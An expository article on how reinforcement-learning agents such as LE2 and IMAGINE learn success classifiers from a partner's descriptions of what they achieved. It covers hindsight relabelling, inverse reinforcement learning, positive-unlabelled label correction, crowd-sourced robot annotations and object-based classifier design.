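# Learning a reward function from descriptions of achieved outcomes, and how it differs from following instructions

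## What it means for an agent to learn what counts as success

In machine learning, an agent is a program that acts in a real or simulated environment and changes its behaviour based on the results. Most agents learn from a score that a programmer has written for them. In reward learning from outcome descriptions, the agent has no such score, and nobody gives it instructions or demonstrations. It tries things, and a social partner, either a person or a program standing in for one, watches and afterwards describes what the agent brought about, for example "you grasped the red cat". From many of these outcome descriptions, paired with the situations they describe, the agent learns a success classifier, which predicts whether a given sentence is true of a given situation. The agent then practises alone and uses the classifier to judge whether its own attempts succeed.

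The experiments that established the approach date from 2018 to 2020 and ran in small simulated worlds, with sentences drawn from fixed lists or simple grammars. Large pretrained models have since taken over parts of the partner's role, but the approach is still easiest to see in these small worlds.

### States, actions and rewards

For their 2020 paper *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues built Playground, a simulated world for an agent called IMAGINE. In one scene, a gripper slides around a flat square containing a red cat, a green tree and some water.

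In Playground, the state is a list of numbers that describes the scene at one moment. It includes the gripper's position, whether the gripper is closed, and each object's type, position, colour and size and whether the gripper holds it. An action is three numbers, two to move the gripper and one to open or close it. The environment dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. Under this rule, an animal grows when the gripper brings it food or water, but a plant grows only when the gripper brings it water. The policy is the part of the agent that chooses actions.

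A reward function scores what happens. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error so that the total reward comes out as large as possible. In the standard formulation, which Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, set out, the quantity to maximise is the expected value of

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{k+1}$$

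where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that the agent normally has no access to the reward function. It receives a number for each step it takes and must learn from experience what earns a good one. An agent that has learned its own reward function can apply it to any state in its memory to check whether that state meets goals it was not pursuing at the time.

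### Why a reward for sentences is hard to write

Writing a reward by hand is difficult even for one task. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, cite a robot that learned to stack one brick on another from a cost function with five fairly complicated terms that had to be weighted carefully. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else avoids this tuning, but the agent then learns nothing until it succeeds by luck.

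Once people state goals in words, the designer needs a test for every sentence. The test for "Grasp red cat" is manageable. The program checks that the gripper holds an object, that the object is a cat, and that its colour falls in the range that counts as red. "Grow any plant" is more complicated, because the program needs a list of plants and has to compare each one's current size with its starting size. Playground has three verbs and 256 achievable goal sentences, and its designers could write all the tests because they had invented both the world and the language.

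Outside such a world, checking whether an agent has succeeded is much harder. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, observe that rewarding an agent for carrying out any instruction in a language requires a full interpreter of that language, which can check each sentence against each state. Their example is an instruction to build an L-like shape from red blocks. The interpreter has to accept every arrangement that satisfies it, wherever the L sits, whichever way it faces and wherever the irrelevant blue blocks lie. At worst, they say, scaling this to natural language means solving language understanding first.

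A subtler difficulty is that whoever writes the reward by hand also fixes what the words mean, including in cases where ordinary speakers might disagree. In their own grid world, Bahdanau and colleagues had to decide whether a block in the top right corner is "above" a block in the bottom left. They ruled, arbitrarily by their own account, that every spatial relation required immediate adjacency.

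### One agent, many goals

A goal-conditioned agent uses a single policy to choose actions based on the state and the current goal. If the goal is "grasp red cat", the gripper should move toward the cat, and if it is "grow green tree", the gripper should fetch the water. In their survey, Colas and colleagues trace the idea of one agent with many goals to 1993, and the single neural network that shares what it learns across goals to 2015. They define a goal as a pair: a compact representation of the goal, such as a vector computed from a sentence, and a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. The function defines success, and the policy determines how the agent pursues it. In the standard version of the problem, engineers supply both the list of goals and the functions.

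Hindsight relabelling makes failed attempts useful to such an agent. Suppose the gripper sets out to grow the tree, misses the water and closes on the cat. As an attempt to grow a tree this earns nothing. Treated as if the goal all along had been to grasp the cat, the same sequence of actions is a success, and the agent can learn from it. The substitution is legitimate because the goal influences which actions the agent picks and has no influence on the environment dynamics: the gripper would have closed on the cat whatever the agent was after. (The learning algorithm must be "off-policy", meaning able to learn from actions chosen for some other purpose.)

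Andrychowicz and colleagues showed the size of the effect on a toy problem. The agent flips one bit at a time in a row of bits and gets a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a target. A standard algorithm solved rows of up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it easily solved rows of up to 50 bits, and a 50-bit row has about $10^{15}$ possible states.

Their method assumes that every goal has a test $f_g$ that returns 1 or 0 for any state, and that a mapping $m$ takes each state to some goal that the state satisfies. When the goal is a position, both are trivial, because the mapping returns the object's final position and the test checks its distance from the goal. When the goal is a sentence, $m$ has to take a scene and return a true sentence about it, which is what a partner who describes outcomes does. Colas and colleagues note in the IMAGINE paper that language suits relabelling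 well for this reason. Earlier systems, including ACTRCE (2019), got their substitute goals from a hard-coded describing function. The success classifier has to learn the test $f_g$.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is an older way to get a reward function without writing one. It starts from recordings of an expert and asks what reward the expert must have been pursuing. In the version that Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, build on, the expert follows a course of action $\tau$ with a probability that rises exponentially with its total reward:

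$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\{r(\tau)\}$$

Learning then means adjusting $r$ to make the recorded behaviour as probable as possible. At each step, the algorithm compares how often the expert visits each state and takes each action with how often an optimal agent would do so under the current $r$. It raises the reward for states and actions that are more frequent in the expert's behaviour and lowers it for those that are less frequent. Each step requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem to find out what the optimal agent would do, which is why exact versions of the method need the environment dynamics in advance.

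Another problem, which more computing power does not solve, is that several reward functions can often explain the same behaviour. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a problem of identifiability. For example, an expert who carries the water to the green tree may want to help the tree grow, to have the water next to the tree, or to keep the water away from the cat.

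### What a person can offer an agent

A person watching the gripper who wants the tree to grow could say so before the gripper moves. An instruction such as "grow green tree" names the goal directly, and instruction-following is the most common use of language in reinforcement learning. But an agent that does not yet know what the words mean learns little from the sentence alone. As Luketina and colleagues note, applying the approach widely requires an automatic way to check whether the agent has completed the task, and such a check amounts to the reward function that was hard to write.

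The person could instead take control and carry the water over. A demonstration shows both the goal and a way to reach it. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) notes that learning from demonstrations usually assumes that the learner can observe the expert's states and actions perfectly, that it can take the same actions, and that the world responds to both in the same way. A person's hand and a two-fingered gripper fail most of these conditions. Inverse reinforcement learning helps somewhat, since an agent that has inferred the goal can look for its own way to reach it.

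Alternatively, the person could wait until the agent has acted and then describe the result. If the gripper happens to bump into the red cat and close on it, the person says "you grasped the red cat". The person doesn't need to know how to operate the gripper or predict what it might achieve. Because the description is true of the state it is paired with, the two can immediately serve as a training example for the success classifier.

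A partner who wants the agent to grow a tree can't describe that outcome as achieved until the agent has brought water to one. If the agent has only grasped a cat, the partner can only describe that. Descriptions therefore depend on the agent's own exploration in a way that instructions and demonstrations do not. They also report what happened without judging it, so "You grasped the red cat" reads the same whether the partner is delighted or appalled. But the partner chooses which outcomes to mention, and Sigaud and colleagues argue that this choice already steers the goals the agent comes to represent.

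Colas and colleagues claim in the IMAGINE paper that people find it easier to give feedback after the fact than instructions beforehand, especially when nobody knows which effects are possible and so can't list the instructions. This is plausible, but a program gave the feedback in their experiments, so they did not measure human effort.

Related research uses the word "description" in a different sense. For Sumers and colleagues, a description gives information about the reward function itself. In their mushroom-picking example, a typical description amounts to "blue is worth −2". *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) uses the term similarly, for messages that point out desirable features. In that study, 104 teacher-learner pairs each played ten games. About 63% of episodes contained evaluative messages (praise or criticism), 34% descriptive ones and only 6% commands. These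 figures suggest that people teaching in their own words judge far more often than they give orders, at least in a game where the best route was hard to spell out. They don't measure how readily people would report outcomes without judging them.

Researchers have continued to study learning from sentences given after the agent has acted, as the early systems did. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (2024) analyses this approach mathematically, treating the sentence as the instruction that the agent's behaviour would have fulfilled.

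### From child development to LE2 and IMAGINE

Robotics researchers drew the approach from developmental psychology. Jean Piaget, one of the founders of that field, showed that children set their own goals and develop through contact with their physical surroundings. He also noticed that they narrate what they are doing. Lev Vygotsky thought children used this talk to form plans and goals, and he observed that they talked more when the task was harder.

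Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, summarise Vygotsky's account of how children come to talk themselves through tasks. Adults first direct a child's attention, explain, encourage and suggest plans, which helps the child do more than it could alone. The child then takes over the adult's part and talks itself through the task aloud (private speech). With practice, this talk becomes shorter and quieter until it is silent (inner speech). The early stages are roughly similar to what happens when a partner describes what an artificial agent has done, and the agent turns those descriptions into goals and judges its own attempts to reach them.

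Developmental robotics, which builds machines to model how children learn, had taken up Piaget's ideas first. Its researchers gave robots intrinsic motivations, which are internal rewards for meeting something new or surprising, or for getting better at something. This work led to autotelic agents (Greek *auto*, self, and *telos*, goal), which choose their own goals and generate their own learning signals. In most systems, a goal was a target to reproduce, such as a set of coordinates or an image. Colas and colleagues criticize such goals for staying concrete and close to what the agent has already experienced. A single image can't represent a goal like "grow any plant", but language can, provided the agent has some way to learn what counts as achieving it.

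*Language Grounding through Social Interactions and Curiosity-Driven Multi-Goal Learning* (Lair, Colas and colleagues, 2019) describes LE2 (Language Enhanced Exploration), in which a simulated robotic arm starts with no list of goals and no external reward, and collects a partner's descriptions of what it has achieved. IMAGINE, developed in 2020 by many of the same researchers, added imagined goals, which are sentences that the agent composes itself and that nobody has yet used to describe its behaviour.

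In both systems the partner was a hard-coded program. LE2's partner had a list of 51 goals and returned the ones the arm had just achieved. Someone still had to write the tests for success, but the agent had no access to them. Lair and colleagues say that a person with an intuitive grasp of what is achievable could in theory replace the program, and the case for the method as a way to avoid hand-written rewards depends on that substitution.

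Most research on language and agents used instructions, but Sigaud and colleagues, two of whom worked on IMAGINE, say the choice to use descriptions was deliberate. They argue that describing what is going on is a large part of how parents teach infants language, and that parents rarely give a command followed by a reward, the pattern common in machine learning. This is a good reason to model descriptions for anyone who wants to understand children, but a weaker one for anyone who only wants a capable robot, because a robot doesn't need to learn as an infant does.

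The LE2 and IMAGINE papers distinguish their agents from the same related systems in almost the same terms. Instruction-following agents receive their goals from outside, while LE2 never receives an instruction and builds its own curriculum from experience. Colas and colleagues call IMAGINE "language-conditioned" rather than "language-instructed" because its policy takes a sentence as input, but the agent chooses the sentence. Two other systems also learned a reward function tied to language. AGILE, by Bahdanau and colleagues, needs a dataset of expert examples, while LE2 and IMAGINE use only what the agent comes across in its own exploration. LC-RL, by Fu and colleagues, uses inverse reinforcement learning and requires known environment dynamics. The IMAGINE paper classes both requirements as extensive expert knowledge that its own agent doesn't need.

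## How a partner's sentences become labelled examples

To train a success classifier, LE2 and IMAGINE need sentences labelled 1 (true of a situation) and 0 (false of it). The partner only describes things that happened, so it supplies only the 1s. The agent infers the 0s from what the partner left unsaid, which is the weakest step in the procedure.

### From sentence to label

At the end of each episode, the partner looks at the final state, $s_T$, and returns the sentences on its list that are true of it. Whether an object has grown depends on its starting size, so Colas and colleagues include in each state both the current measurements and how much each has changed since the episode began.

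A description in IMAGINE starts with "you", as in "you grasp red door". The agent drops the "you" and keeps "grasp red door" as a goal that it can set itself later. If $\mathcal{G}_{known}$ is the set of goals the agent has collected so far, and $\mathcal{G}_{SP}(s_T)$ is the set the partner has just named, the labels are

$$r(s_T, g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \in \mathcal{G}_{SP}(s_T) \\ 0 & \text{if } g \in \mathcal{G}_{known} \setminus \mathcal{G}_{SP}(s_T) \end{cases}$$

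The backslash removes from the first set everything that is also in the second. LE2 uses the same rule.

Suppose the agent knows six goals and ends an episode in the bottom left corner, holding the red cat, with the tree and the water untouched. The partner says "you go bottom left", "you grasp red cat", "you grasp any cat" and "you grasp any red thing". (Playground's grammar would allow a few more true sentences, left out here to keep the list short.)

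| Goal | Known before? | Spoken? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| go bottom left | yes | yes | 1 |
| grasp red cat | yes | yes | 1 |
| grasp any cat | yes | yes | 1 |
| go top right | yes | no | 0 |
| grasp green tree | yes | no | 0 |
| grow red cat | yes | no | 0 |
| grasp any red thing | no | yes | 1, and the goal joins the known set |

Four sentences have produced seven labelled examples, and the number of examples per sentence rises as the agent's list grows. IMAGINE's partner can describe 192 of Playground's 256 goals (the designers kept back the other 64 for testing). Once the agent has heard the sentences for all 192, a few sentences about a final state are enough to label it for every one of those goals.

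The agent creates labels only for sentences it has heard. If nobody has yet said "you grasp blue lamp", this episode produces no label for it. A partner who never mentions some type of outcome therefore leaves a gap in the agent's repertoire but adds no errors to the data. Errors arise when a partner mentions an outcome on one occasion but doesn't mention it when it happens on another.

Colas and colleagues give their partner three properties. Precision means that every description is accurate, and exhaustiveness means that the partner gives all the valid descriptions for each episode. The positive labels depend on precision and the negative ones on exhaustiveness. The third property, full presence, means that the partner describes every episode.

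### Far more failures than successes

In any one episode, an agent fails at most of the goals it knows. Lair and colleagues report that for some of LE2's goals, as many as 95% of the examples were negative. A classifier that labelled every example negative would then be right 95% of the time, but an agent that relied on it would never get a reward. The number of examples also varies between goals, because the agent discovers easy goals early by chance and gathers many examples of them, while a newly discovered goal has almost none.

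Lair and colleagues dealt with both problems by drawing similar amounts of training data for each goal where they could and making sure that at least 20% of the examples were positive. IMAGINE's training batches contain every known goal at least once, and the share of positive examples is set at 20% for each goal.

Rebalancing the data changes what the classifier's score means. On the raw data, a well-trained classifier's score is the probability that the partner would say the sentence. After rebalancing, the score is higher for any goal that was rare in the raw data. This makes little difference to the scores of clear successes if the partner mentions every goal achieved, but it matters a good deal if the partner leaves some out.

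### When a true sentence goes unsaid

Suppose a partner mentions each true outcome with probability $q = 0.3$, regardless of what the outcome is. If the agent grasps the red cat 100 times, about 30 of the final states get the label 1 and about 70 get the label 0, although the cat is in the gripper in all of them. Nothing in the states distinguishes the two groups, so a classifier can do no better than give every state a score of 0.3. IMAGINE's reward function returns 1 only when a score exceeds 0.5, so if it were trained on the raw data, the agent would get no reward for grasping the cat. The same holds for any $q$ below 0.5.

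Statisticians know this problem as learning from positive and unlabelled data: some examples are certainly positive, and the rest are a mixture. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out the correction. A precise partner never mentions an outcome that didn't happen, so

$$P(\text{spoken} \mid s) = q \cdot P(\text{achieved} \mid s)$$

and dividing the classifier's score by $q$ recovers the probability of success. In practice this means lowering the threshold from 0.5 to $0.5q$, which is 0.15 in the example. The order in which the classifier ranks states needs no correction, since every score has shrunk by the same factor.

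The agent doesn't know $q$ but can estimate it by averaging the classifier's scores over described outcomes kept out of training. Elkan and Noto tried this on artificial data in which 20% of the positives were labelled, and 20 held-out examples gave an estimate of 0.193. The method assumes that a described state determines whether the outcome occurred, which is true for every sentence in Playground. Without some such assumption, $q$ can't be estimated from the data because, as *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out, a shortage of labels is equally consistent with a rare outcome and with a low rate of labelling.

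Rebalancing acts as a rough correction of its own. Let $a$ be the share of episodes in which the agent achieves the goal and $\beta$ the share of positives after rebalancing. Unspoken successes make up $(1-q)a$ of the raw data, hidden among negatives that total $1-qa$. If the classifier can otherwise tell success from failure perfectly, its score $p$ for a success satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \cdot \frac{1-qa}{(1-q)\,a}$$

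With $\beta$ at 20% and $q$ at 0.3, a goal that the agent achieves in 5% of episodes gets a score of 0.88 instead of 0.3, well above the threshold. Successes the partner didn't mention are still mislabelled in the data, but real failures outnumber them so heavily that they have little effect.

That protection weakens as the agent improves. If the agent achieves the goal in 20% of episodes, the score falls to 0.63, and at 50% it falls to 0.38, so the agent stops getting rewards for something it has learned to do. An agent dividing its time among 192 goals is unlikely to reach such rates on most of them, but a robot with five jobs easily could. IMAGINE's fixed ratio can also lower the score for a common outcome. If the agent achieves a goal half the time and the partner mentions it 60% of the time, cutting the positives to 20% lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.47. LE2 avoids this because it sets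 only a minimum.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, make a related argument about rewards learned from expert demonstrations. Treating all of an agent's own attempts as failures is reasonable while it behaves randomly and becomes less accurate as it learns the task, so they treat the attempts as unlabelled instead. (AGILE has its own way of handling false negatives.)

Rebalancing also makes the classifier more likely to reward doubtful states. In the 5% example, it would reward any state with only a 19% chance of being a success, given the information available to the classifier. All this arithmetic assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities. Elkan and Noto warn that decision trees usually don't produce such scores without further adjustment, and LE2's classifier is a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees.

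An agent can't simply ignore what its partner leaves unmentioned, because a classifier that sees only positive examples learns to answer yes to everything. Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, faced this problem with photographs that each carried one correct label out of many possible ones. They found that assuming every other label is false gets nearly all of them right, but the few mistakes can still reduce performance significantly. One of their remedies is to give the assumed negatives less weight, so that together they count as much as the one confirmed positive. On average, this is equivalent to picking one unmentioned label at random each time and treating it as false. Another method, which estimates the missing labels during training, used one label per photograph and came close to the results of full labelling on a collection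 with 20 possible labels. An agent whose partner sometimes forgets to mention outcomes could use either method.

Treating $q$ as constant is the least realistic part of this analysis, though most methods in the field do so, according to the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018). People leave some things out much more often than others. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) compared people's captions for photographs with a separate record of the objects in them. The object people omitted most was mentioned in the captions about half as often as it appeared in the pictures. They trained one part of a model to predict whether something is present and another to predict whether a person would mention it if it were. This in effect replaces $q$ with a quantity that depends on the picture, and the model recognised objects better than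 a classifier trained directly on the captions. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* instead adjusts the threshold under a weaker assumption about which positives get labels.

### IMAGINE with a less helpful partner

Colas and colleagues tested what happens when the partner describes less. They measured success on the 64 goals that the partner never describes, using five runs per condition, and compared each result with that of a baseline agent that had a fully present, exhaustive partner but could not imagine goals. In their main experiments, the baseline succeeded on 51% of attempts at these goals, compared with 76% for an agent that could imagine goals.

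The agent with imagination did about as well as the comparison agent when the partner had a 10% chance of being present in each episode. It did significantly better when the partner was present for the first 10% of episodes and never returned. *ACTRCE* (2019) had already included a variant in which the teacher stops speaking after the first 10%, or the first 1%, of training frames, and Colas and colleagues describe their result as consistent with it.

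They compare the early partner to a parent whose child needs less attention as it grows. Timing is probably enough to explain the result. Both partners describe about the same number of episodes, but the early one leaves the agent with a usable reward function while most of its practice is still ahead. Playground also suits a partner who leaves early, because the agent encounters all the describable goals within the first few thousand episodes. In LE2's world, the agent takes longer to reach the harder outcomes, which involve using one object to get another. A partner who left early could miss these outcomes, and the agent would then never learn the sentences that describe them.

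In another test, the partner was always present but gave only one positive and one negative description per episode. In a further variant, the partner gave such a pair in only half of the episodes. In both cases, the agent's performance again did not differ significantly from the comparison agent's, but with only five runs per condition, the statistical test could have missed a moderate difference.

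These results suggest that an agent can manage with far fewer sentences than the standard partner provides, but neither experiment tests the partner analysed above, who forgets to mention a success that the agent then records as a failure. When the partner is sometimes absent, the agent gets less data, but the partner still mentions every success whenever present, so no success gets a false label. In the test with two sentences per episode, the partner states the negative outright, so the agent doesn't have to infer failure from silence.

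An explicit negative also differs from an ordinary description of what happened. Someone watching the gripper close on a cat might naturally say that it grasped the cat. To add that it did not go to the top right corner, the person has to think of a goal the agent knows and check that the agent did not achieve it.

Colas and colleagues did not test precision. One of their NeurIPS reviewers asked why not, and the published version lists unreliable feedback as future work. Mistaken descriptions could well do more damage than omissions. Positive examples are scarce, so each wrong positive makes up a larger share of the positives than a wrong negative does of the negatives, and rebalancing gives it extra weight.

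### What happened when people wrote the descriptions

The year after IMAGINE, *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) used descriptions from real people. It started with 3,000 recorded episodes of a robot arm working over a desk with drawers, a cabinet and loose objects. The recordings came from another project, in which the robot was still learning by trial and error, and many show it completing no task. Paid workers recruited online watched the videos and wrote 6,000 descriptions, two per episode.

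The workers had to describe only what the robot had completed and phrase it as a command, such as "open the left drawer" instead of "opening the left drawer". If the robot tried to pick up a marker and just missed, they had to write something like "reach to the marker". These sentences are outcome descriptions, even though they look like instructions, because the workers wrote them after seeing what the robot did.

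The workers produced 1,699 different sentences, too many for anyone to be exhaustive. Nair and colleagues instead made negative examples by pairing each sentence with the before-and-after images from an episode that had a different sentence. They also swapped the order of the sentence's own images, so that an opening drawer became a closing one. In a simulated version of the task, removing the mismatched pairs cut the success rate from 56% to 27%.

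Mismatched pairs also create false negatives. In the final dataset, "open the left drawer" appears 140 times and "open left drawer" 101 times. An episode described by one of these sentences can be labelled a failure at the other, which means the same thing. Nair and colleagues knew this could happen and found that the classifier still learned a usable reward.

People leave many true descriptions unrecorded, as the captioned photographs in MS-COCO show. Each photograph has five captions, and researchers commonly treat the captions of other photographs as false for it. *ECCV Caption* (2022) used models to find likely matches and people to check them, and found 3.58 times as many true captions as the original dataset had recorded. By that count, the original had recorded about 28% of the true captions, well below the 50% at which a classifier trained on raw data stops giving rewards. This is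 consistent with the robot result, because most randomly chosen captions are false, as are most of the robot's mismatched pairs, so the errors are a small part of the negatives.

With a reward function trained on the workers' sentences, the real robot succeeded in an average of 66% of trials across five tasks, with ten trials per task. It opened the left drawer in nine of ten trials and the right drawer in four. Without the reversed images, the average success rate was 36%.

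Cleaning the data mattered even more. Nair and colleagues removed the episodes in which workers wrote that the robot did nothing or that they couldn't tell what it was doing, leaving 1,600 of the 3,000. When these episodes were kept, average success fell to 26%. They note that workers often wrote "do nothing" when they were unsure, so part of the problem was imprecise labels. The large number of such episodes also made the rarer, more informative sentences a smaller share of the data. Ten trials per task is a small sample, but the drop is large and shows a kind of noise that a coded partner never produces.

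### Whether the hand-written reward has only moved

The most serious objection to LE2 and IMAGINE is that the reward is still written by hand, but as part of the partner. The partner has a coded test for every sentence it can say, 51 in LE2 and 192 in IMAGINE. Lair and colleagues had written the true reward function themselves, so they were able to train a comparison agent directly on it.

Besides describing outcomes, IMAGINE's partner sets up the scene. The agent announces its goal at the start of each episode, and the partner adds what the goal requires. If the goal mentions a red cat, the partner puts one in the scene. If the goal is to grow something, it adds a supply that will work. Without this help, only about 3% of scenes would contain a red cat, assuming three objects drawn evenly from 32 types and three colours. Successes would be rarer and the data more imbalanced. The choice of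 supply also reveals part of the environment dynamics that the agent is supposed to discover, since the partner never adds food when the goal is to grow a plant. Colas and colleagues justify the arrangement as a model of how parents set up tasks just within a child's reach. This is a reasonable model of childhood, but it makes the agent's autonomy depend on a designer who knows what every goal requires.

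Lair and colleagues reply that a person could replace the program. Colas and colleagues add that their tests with fewer descriptions are a step towards using descriptions from people.

The reply is right in principle about what the method needs. The agent uses the partner's sentences and never the partner's code, so the learning rule works the same whoever produces them. The workload isn't unreasonable either. IMAGINE's runs last about 96,000 episodes, so a partner who is present for the first 10% describes roughly 9,600 episodes, about three times as many as Nair and colleagues had people describe.

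Exhaustiveness is harder to get from a real person, who would have to mention every true sentence among up to 192 after every episode, including dull ones such as "you grasp any red thing". A checklist would help, but someone who ticks yes or no for each goal is supplying the reward directly instead of describing what happened, and that takes a great deal of labour. If people describe only what they notice, the agent has to stop treating unmentioned goals as failures, or at least correct for the omissions. Nair and colleagues dropped the assumption of exhaustiveness, which LE2 and IMAGINE depend on, and their method worked with real people.

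Their experiment also provides an example that another of IMAGINE's reviewers asked for, a real situation in which a person could label the goals an agent had reached but could not say whether it had reached the goal it was set. The workers watched recordings of a robot with no goal stated, so they could describe what the robot had done but could not judge whether it had succeeded.

A person can therefore do the labelling instead of a program, without any coded tests. Nair and colleagues didn't show that a person can do the rest of the partner's job. Nobody had to rearrange the desk to suit a goal the robot had chosen, and because the workers described old recordings, their sentences didn't influence what the robot tried next. In LE2 and IMAGINE that influence is central, since each new description gives the agent another goal to pursue and so changes what the partner will see.

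## The success classifier and how far it generalises

The success classifier must give a yes-or-no answer for states that are not in its labelled examples. Memorising those examples would not help, because positions and sizes vary continuously, so the same state almost never comes up twice. An agent that composes its own goals must also judge success for goals described in sentences that nobody has ever used.

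### LE2: averaged word vectors and a random forest

LE2's world contains a flat robotic arm with three joints, two sticks, and two objects that the arm can pick up with the matching stick. The partner's 51 sentences range from "Shift the hand to the right" to "Move the magnet to the bottom right area". Lair and colleagues represent each goal as the average of the word vectors in its sentence. They take these vectors from GloVe, a ready-made collection in which words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors.

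Averaging discards word order. "Bring the cat to the dog" and "bring the dog to the cat" have the same average, so a classifier that receives only the average can't tell them apart. None of LE2's 51 sentences is a reordering of another, so averaging does no harm there.

Each decision tree in LE2's random forest applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single numbers, such as whether the gripper is above a certain height, and the trees then vote. Lair and colleagues chose a random forest because it trained quickly and did well with few examples in preliminary tests.

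They measured its quality by precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported successes that are real, so every false positive lowers it. Recall is the share of real successes that the classifier reports. The F1 score combines the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and is high only when both are high.

When Lair and colleagues pooled the examples for all goals, precision and recall looked almost perfect from the beginning of training. When they calculated the same measures for each goal and averaged them, the classifier needed around 80,000 episodes to become almost perfect. The test data contained equal amounts for every discovered goal, but pooling can still hide poor performance on one of them. Suppose there are ten goals with 100 test states each. Nine are easy, with 50 successes each, and the classifier recognises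 all 450. The tenth is new, with five successes, and the classifier misses them all, so recall for that goal is zero. Pooled recall is still 450 out of 455, or 99%, while recall averaged by goal is 90%.

Accuracy matters most for new goals, and Lair and colleagues warn that an agent can get stuck if the classifier is slow to improve on them. They could see the problem because they had written the true tests of success and could compare the classifier's judgments with them. With a human partner there would be no such tests, and someone would have to check each goal by hand.

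All of this concerns sentences the agent had already heard. The LE2 paper leaves new sentences to future work and suggests training the sentence encoder together with the rest of the system, as IMAGINE does, so that what the agent learned about one description could carry over to similar ones.

### IMAGINE: one object at a time

IMAGINE uses no pretrained word vectors or language models, because Colas and colleagues wanted an agent with no prior knowledge of language. Each word has its own slot in a list, so at the outset "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "grow". An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, converts the sentence into a vector of 100 numbers. The LSTM trains jointly with the classifier, so the vector comes to hold whatever helps in judging success.

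The classifier receives the state in pieces, one for each object. Each piece has 39 numbers describing the object: 32 for its type, two for position, three for colour, one for size and one for whether the gripper holds it. Three more numbers describe the agent's body, covering its position and the gripper. The piece also includes the change in each of these 42 numbers since the start of the episode, for a total of 84. No number marks an object as an animal or a plant. Those categories appear only in the partner's language, so the classifier has to learn which types they cover.

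A small network then converts the sentence vector into a mask of 84 numbers between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each number in the piece by the matching number in the mask, which lets some features through and suppresses others. One shared network scores every masked piece between 0 and 1, and a logical OR combines the scores:

$$\mathcal{R}(s, g) = \text{OR}\left(\left[\,f\left(s_i \odot \alpha^g\right)\right]_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

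Here $s_i$ is the piece for object $i$, $\alpha^g$ is the mask for the goal $g$, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, $f$ is the shared network and $N$ is the number of objects, normally three. The OR returns 1 if any score exceeds 0.5.

Take the goal "grasp red cat" and two final states, with invented scores:

| Final state | Red cat | Second object | Third object | Highest score | Reward |
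|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper holds the red cat | 0.93 | Green tree: 0.02 | Water: 0.04 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Gripper holds a green cat | 0.31 | Green cat: 0.22 | Water: 0.03 | 0.31 | 0 |

In the second state, something is red, something is a cat and something is in the gripper, but no single object is all three. Because the network scores each object alone, it can't combine the redness of one with the grasping of another. Adding the scores instead of taking an OR would give 0.56 and a false positive. For a goal like "go bottom left", the objects don't matter, and every piece can score high because each includes the body's position.

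The partner says "you grasp red cat" without pointing at anything, so the label applies to the whole scene and the shared network must learn which object it refers to. This requires passing gradients from the final answer back to the individual scores and the LSTM, which a hard threshold would prevent. Colas and colleagues therefore trained a small network in advance to imitate the OR.

The masks are partly readable. In the run that Colas and colleagues examined, the mask for a sentence about a dog suppressed the dog slot and let the other types through, the reverse of what one would expect. A dog then produces values near 0 and anything else produces a value near 1, so the network detects a match by the absence of a signal. The mask for "go top" picked out the body's vertical position, and the masks for "grow" goals picked out the change in the object's size.

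Objects start at random sizes between 0.2 and 0.3, so a tree that measures 0.28 at the end may have grown from 0.21 or been 0.28 all along. Only the recorded change, 0.07 or zero, distinguishes the two cases. LE2 also needs the recorded change for "Shift the hand to the right". The robot classifier that Nair and colleagues trained on crowd workers' descriptions detects change by comparing the first image of an episode with the current one. They point out that "move right" therefore always means right of the starting point, so a robot that reapplies the test from each new position keeps moving right.

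IMAGINE updates the classifier and the LSTM every 1,200 episodes, using up to 100 batches of 512 examples. It holds out a fifth of the latest 1,200 episodes and stops the update early if the F1 score on them hasn't improved for ten batches in a row. The classifier trains only on final states, but during practice the agent applies it to states from any point in an episode.

### Object-based and flat classifiers compared

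Colas and colleagues measured how much the one-object-at-a-time design contributes by comparing it with a flat classifier, which takes the whole scene as one list and applies a single mask to it. They trained both on the final states of 50,000 recorded episodes and tested them on states from any moment of other episodes.

| Classifier | F1 on training goals | F1 on unseen goals |
|---|---|---|
| Object-based | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.22 |
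| Flat | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

The flat classifier does poorly even on sentences it was trained on. It receives the objects as a list with three fixed positions, and what it learns about a red cat in the first position doesn't carry over to a red cat in the third. The object-based classifier uses the same network for every position, so what it learns from an object in one position applies to the others. Colas and colleagues judged the flat classifier too inaccurate to train a policy and used the object-based one in all their other experiments.

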